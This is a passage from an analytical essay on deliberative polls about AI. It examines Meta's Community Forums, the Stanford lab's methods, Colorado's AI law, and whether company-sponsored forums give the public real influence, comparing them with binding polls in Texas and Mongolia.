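A more radical idea is to replace the participants with models, which would remove the need for recruitment. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this against a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from the survey answers of real respondents and had them debate in groups of six. The simulated citizens matched neither the real panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

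### From hundreds of people to millions

Deliberation Day, the proposed national holiday, would need 100,000 rooms and 100,000 trained moderators for every million people meeting in groups of ten. Gelauff and colleagues argue that servers and automated moderation could replace most of these at a much lower cost. They are probably right about the cost, since their platform has already removed travel, venues, catering and moderator training from the budget. Organizers can now afford to hold a two-hour event on a narrow question, whereas they once had to fill a weekend to justify the flights.

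No event has yet approached the scale of Deliberation Day. The largest on the platform, the 2022 metaverse poll, assigned 7,863 people to 890 rooms. A little over 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. Some human work also grows with the number of participants. If one room in a hundred needed a supervisor, a million participants would produce a thousand such cases in a day. An expert panel also can't answer many more questions from 100,000 groups than from 100, so most groups would only hear answers to other groups' questions.

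Recruitment is the larger obstacle, and Gelauff and colleagues list it among the remaining costs. In 2023, YouGov interviewed more than ten people for each one who deliberated. Organizers also pay participants for their time, as Goyal and colleagues note. Attendance is less predictable online because participants have not booked flights and can easily drop out.

Organizers could save that expense by opening the event to anyone, but they would lose the representative sample unless nearly everyone came, as Fishkin's trilemma predicts. Gelauff and colleagues see another benefit in mass events, which is that they give people practice in being citizens. That is a reasonable goal, but a company or legislature would not learn from such an event what the public wants.

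Automation may even make recruitment harder. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation that uses AI than one run by humans, and that people with positive attitudes toward AI were more willing than others. In a poll about AI, this would filter participants by the attitude the poll is meant to measure.

Another question is how much attention each person gives and receives. The Industry-Wide Forum assigned 535 people to rooms that ran for a combined 88 hours, according to the platform's records. With one speaker at a time, that allows an average of at most about ten minutes of speaking time per person. Participants spent an average of about an hour and 40 minutes in the rooms, out of two and a half hours scheduled.

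The voters who met in Texas in 2019 had four days together, including the meals and coffee breaks that Gelauff and colleagues say they have not managed to reproduce online. Even the Finnish trial scheduled nearly six hours of discussion on the platform, so its reassuring result is weak evidence about events less than half as long.

### Will governments use the results?

A small deliberative poll can matter if someone in authority has asked for it. In March 2024, 468 people in Taiwan spent two hours deliberating on how to use AI to protect the integrity of information, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs published the report. The lab's poll on Colorado's AI law had a less direct route to decision-makers.

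Colorado's 2024 law covers predictive systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on its proposals, with control groups of 273 and 67, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. They discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build and use these systems. The Colorado sample was very small for judging opinion in the state. Even in a perfectly random sample, a percentage based on 52 people could be off by about 14 points in either direction.

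That same month, Governor Jared Polis called together a working group to rewrite the law, which technology companies had attacked as unworkable. Business and technology groups negotiated privately with civil-rights and labor groups, as TSS Colorado reported in *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). In March 2026 they agreed unanimously on a replacement. Companies would have to tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision about them, and explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days. People could request a human review of that decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and they could not sue under the new law.

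The legislature still had to pass the plan, and the original law was due to take effect on June 30. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had sponsored that law, told Birkeland (2026, *AI policy group makes recommendations*) that he wanted consumers to know about a decision and have a chance to correct it. The poll covered both subjects, but TSS Colorado's account of the negotiations describes no role for the poll.

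The lab has had some access to national politicians. In December 2025 it co-hosted a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI, where Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ro Khanna spoke about regulation and public trust, according to the Hoover Institution. Neither had asked the public a question in advance or promised to respond to the answer, though a legislature could do both with a sample of a few hundred people.

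## Do forums sponsored by companies give the public any influence over AI?

Meta can change a chatbot without waiting for a legislature, so a forum it sponsors could affect AI sooner than a poll about a bill. But Meta's early promises were modest. In November 2022 it presented the Community Forums as a tool to help it make decisions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Clegg wrote before the 2023 forum that the principles participants favored "could then help inform our systems", but he firmly committed only to publishing the findings.

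Meta kept that commitment. In April 2024, its governance director, Jennifer Broxmeyer, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that teams at the company "have been reviewing these findings". Broxmeyer named no product changes but announced another forum, which took place that October.

The promises became more specific after the 2024 forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said Meta would explain on its website how it was using the results and would support independent researchers who wanted to study the data. The lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what Meta had done.

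### What changed after each forum

By June 2026, Meta's website gave this account of the forums.

| Forum | Guiding question | What Meta says it did with the results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, metaverse | How far are platform owners responsible for acting against bullying and harassment? | Added "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds |
| 2023, chatbots | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users? | Drew on them for user notifications, chatbot memory and a more neutral default |
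| 2024, AI agents | How should agents personalize a user's experience, and how should agents and users interact? | Names no change |
| 2025, AI agents (Industry-Wide Forum) | How should people use agents, and where do they see the most value? | Names no change |
| 2025, AI wearables | How will expectations of privacy evolve, and who should set the rules? | Briefed its product teams |

Meta's most specific claim is that the 2022 forum "played a direct role" in adding mute assist to the tools it offers people who build virtual worlds. This is a little odd, because mute assist works in public worlds, while Meta says elsewhere that it chose to focus the forum on closed ones. Meta may have applied participants' views on automatic monitoring to public worlds too, but it doesn't explain how.

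The claims about 2023 are harder to check. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says participants guided features such as user notifications and helped designers choose a more neutral starting personality for AI agents. It gives no product names or dates and does not describe what Meta had planned before the forum, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forum changed a decision or supported one Meta would have made anyway. A company could arrive at similar controls without the forum's results. In February 2024, two months before those results came out, OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT that let users see and delete what it had stored.

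For the wearables forum, Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports only that product teams "receive briefings on this work".

Meta has a reason for being vague, because it picks broad topics that affect a whole category of decisions and says the results can influence several of them over a number of years. That is plausible, but it means no single decision could show that Meta had ignored a forum. Meta could solve most of this problem by listing the proposals and marking each as adopted or rejected, with a reason. Publishing results and supporting researchers are useful because they let outsiders check the lab's work, but they give participants no influence over a product.

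### Romantic chatbots

On one subject, participants' views can be compared with Meta's internal rules. Chang and colleagues reported in April 2024 that, after deliberating in 2023, between 72.8% and 78.2% of participants in each country agreed that chatbots should limit conversations to friendly companionship.

In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed the contents of a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of the Reuters story. They prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff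 and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit sexualized role play between adults and minors. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. The company declined to provide the updated document.

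This doesn't prove that Meta knowingly overrode the forum's results, which were advisory and may never have reached the people who wrote the rules. The forum also sampled only adults, and the companionship proposal was about chatbots in general, so the 70% figures don't measure public opinion on what chatbots may say to children. A company shouldn't need a deliberative poll to know that chatbots must not have romantic conversations with children. The adult sample also left out teenagers, who are a large part of the audience. A letter to Meta from Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a survey in which 72% of teens had used AI companion chatbots.

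The comparison does show that Meta's rules still allowed such conversations sixteen months after the results came out, despite opposition from a large majority in four countries. This became public only because a journalist reported it. Stone's reply dealt only with minors. He did not address whether chatbots should have romantic conversations with adults, which most participants had also opposed when asked about companionship. In March 2026 Meta was still saying that participants' concern for vulnerable users "has informed our product strategy", without saying how.

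Siu responded to the Reuters story three weeks later, arguing that companies should consult the public before problems emerge instead of fixing them afterward. But Meta had already held two forums on generative AI. Siu cited them as a promising example but did not discuss why they failed to prevent the rules she was criticizing.

### Who chooses the questions?

Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, criticized public input at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a 2025 speech. She said the companies keep control of the agenda and key questions are often "off the table", according to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. In 2023, Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics together with the Stanford lab, Democracy Technologies reported. Meta also chose the countries.

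The researcher Canning Malkin has studied this problem in both public and corporate projects. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes the purpose, design and outcomes of deliberations that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Malkin told Democracy Technologies that governments rarely approach deliberation neutrally either, and that their political needs set "a ceiling" before anyone recruits participants. This partly defends Meta, because someone has to write the agenda and a ministry has interests too, although voters can at least punish a government for leaving something out.

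Since 2023 the guiding questions have mostly been about how products should behave or how people should use them. Participants in the 2024 forum were asked how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. In the wearables forum, participants also considered a future in which AI glasses are common, and said who should then decide how people use them in public. The guiding questions didn't include whether participants wanted that future.

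The wearables forum came closest to addressing power. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that American support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. After deliberating, 38.9% wanted governments to decide how people use them in public, while 23.9% wanted companies to decide. Participants could also reject a feature outright, as most did with glasses that automatically select what to record. But the rules they discussed applied to people wearing the glasses, not to what companies may build.

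None of the guiding questions covers how fast companies should develop AI, or whether they should build certain systems at all. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered American voters, half of whom said that AI was moving too fast. Voters of both parties also wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future.

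That poll also had an interested sponsor, a new organization launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress. AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. By Fishkin's standards, an ordinary poll records first impressions. A deliberative poll could show whether those impressions change once people have weighed the benefits of faster development against the risks.

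A company has little reason to pay for a poll on whether to slow down AI development. It can accept almost any answer on how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot, but an informed majority for slowing down would be much harder to accept. A single company could also argue, with some justification, that its competitors would carry on regardless. Governments are better placed to ask the question because they can set rules for every company at once.

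### Who has to listen?

Participants have no assured way to question the people who will decide what to do with their answers. Siu writes that participants put questions to "experts and policymakers", while Meta says the panels consist of industry experts who clarify contested issues and correct misinformation. Neither says that participants can question the managers responsible for the product. Democracy Technologies found that some participants in 2023 were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen afterward.

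The calls that the lab promised to hold with past participants address part of this criticism. They tell people what became of their input, which most surveys don't do. But the lab hosts them after the event, so participants cannot press whoever rejected a proposal.

A more serious objection is that nothing obliges Meta to act on the results. Chwalisz raises this objection about AI companies generally, and *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) contrasts Meta's forums, which only inform decisions, with its Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts are binding. Meta set up the board in 2020 to hear final appeals over content moderation and funds it through an irrevocable trust.

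The board also makes broader recommendations, which Meta can reject but responds to publicly in every case. By late 2022, the company had committed to implementing, or exploring how to implement, 75% of them, according to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022). But Democracy Technologies notes that Meta drew criticism for not following the board's advice to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had threatened his opponents with violence. Critics could object only because they knew what the board had recommended and what Meta had done. Meta could respond to its forums in the same way and still make the final decision.

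Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told the same publication that it was "a fair question" whether a company would use the results. Rose said the commitment was "very real", but that Meta was still working out how to bring democratic input into its systems. That answer was reasonable in 2023, when the program was a year old, but it is less convincing after three more forums and two years of promises to disclose more.

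Anthropic has shown that a company can make its use of public input easier to trace. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for AI. Democracy Technologies reported that Anthropic had agreed in advance to build a small experimental version of its chatbot Claude based on the results. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from this research. Adding one principle is a small change, and Anthropic still chose which one to adopt.

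The remaining criticism is that forums may lend legitimacy to decisions a company has already made. Chwalisz asked whether a process commissioned by the organization it is meant to govern can ever be real oversight or is only "legitimacy-seeking". She still regards the experiments as important building blocks.

Meta's account of the 2024 forum gives her some support. Meta takes the results as a sign of broad public support in the five countries for personalized AI, then discusses "personal superintelligence", the strategy Mark Zuckerberg announced in July 2025. Participants had discussed what agents should remember and whether they should ask clarifying questions, but they had not endorsed that strategy, which did not yet exist. This doesn't prove that Meta held the forum to win approval, since a company may sincerely want advice and also quote the parts it likes. But it is a good reason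 to read the lab's report rather than Meta's summary.

### What the safeguards can answer

The lab's best defense is how it runs the forums, with vetted briefings, competing experts and a control group. It also publishes detailed results, including ones that are awkward for the sponsor, such as the finding that Americans had a lower opinion of AI in 2025 than in 2023. Fishkin says in Real Progressives' *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* that his projects have no agenda for how proposals should fare, and that he often guesses the outcome wrong. He was talking about deliberative polls in general, not about corporate sponsors.

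These safeguards mainly protect the discussion from a sponsor who wants a particular answer. Some are weaker than others. In the wearables forum, the advisory committee also supplied many of the experts, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, so a bias in its membership could affect both the briefing and the panel. More importantly, a balanced briefing doesn't prevent the sponsor from leaving a question off the agenda, and a control group doesn't affect what the company does next.

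Meta sponsored the Industry-Wide Forum with five other companies and hopes the format will serve as a blueprint for the industry. Having several sponsors helps somewhat, because it is harder for one firm to tailor the questions to its own product. But all six companies have a commercial interest in AI, so they may share reasons to avoid certain questions.

Siu defends the method and also calls on policymakers to encourage deliberation. She accepts much of the critics' argument about follow-up but believes the forums are worth holding in the meantime.

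### Two polls that decision-makers could not ignore

Deliberative polls have sometimes had more influence than this, including in Texas, where companies sponsored them. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities there polled their customers on how to meet future demand. The state's Public Utility Commission required the utilities to involve the public in planning and reviewed their plans. On average across the eight polls, the share of customers willing to pay somewhat more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The utilities added wind power to their plans, and in 1999 the legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years.

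Real Progressives credits the polls with "a massive shift toward wind energy". The polls probably helped start the shift, but federal tax credits, new transmission lines and the strong winds of West Texas also contributed a lot.

Mongolia went further in 2017, when its parliament passed a law requiring a deliberative poll before any amendment to the constitution. That April, 669 randomly selected citizens met in the capital, Ulaanbaatar. Support for adding a second chamber of parliament fell from about 61% to about 30%, and the amendments that parliament passed in 2019 kept a single chamber.

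The Texas utilities had to take a plan to a regulator who knew what their customers had said, and Mongolia's parliament could not lawfully amend the constitution without holding a deliberative poll, though neither had to do what participants wanted. In each case, a particular decision was pending and everyone knew who would make it. Fishkin told Real Progressives that officials facing a difficult choice like to share responsibility for it with the public, and that a highly visible poll creates pressure to carry out the results.

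No regulator required Meta's AI forums or the Industry-Wide Forum, and the companies did not tie them to a scheduled decision. By contrast, a government ministry was behind the Taiwanese poll of March 2024. That July, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that makes large platforms verify who is paying for advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the poll, has credited citizens' deliberations with helping to bring it about. But the ministry was acting by choice, and another minister could have ignored the report.
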